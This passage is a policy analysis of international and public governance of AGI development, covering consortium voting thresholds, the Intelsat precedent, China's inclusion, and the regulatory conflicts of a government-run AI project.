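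With 52% of the votes, the United States could win any decision that needed only a simple majority. Requiring two thirds would change this, but the effect would depend on which decisions needed the larger majority. If the project needed two thirds of the votes to start training a more powerful model, members with slightly more than a third could block it. If it needed two thirds to stop, the same members could keep a dangerous training run going. Members might also ignore votes in a crisis. A country that holds some of the chips or part of the weights could then stop the work by withholding them, while a country with only a vote would depend on the others to respect it.

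Intelsat is evidence that countries can own and run an important technology together. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a broken satellite could not cause a global catastrophe and controlling the network would not have let anyone seize power. A consortium of democracies would leave out China, which might speed up its own development in response. Admitting China could reduce that danger, but would make it harder for the members to trust one another with the model weights.

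A looser alternative would keep AGI in private companies and encourage people in many countries to buy shares in them. That would spread the profits, but a small shareholder has no power to stop a dangerous training run.

The case for a cautious public project rests partly on the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which such a project encourages private firms to be more careful. The project would have this effect only if the firms thought it had a serious chance of success. It could also give the government its own experts on advanced AI and publish safety methods that a company might keep secret. But the government could not stop the private projects without regulating them too. A department that both built and regulated AI would have reasons to overlook its own faults, as the Soviet ministry did, and to hold back its competitors.
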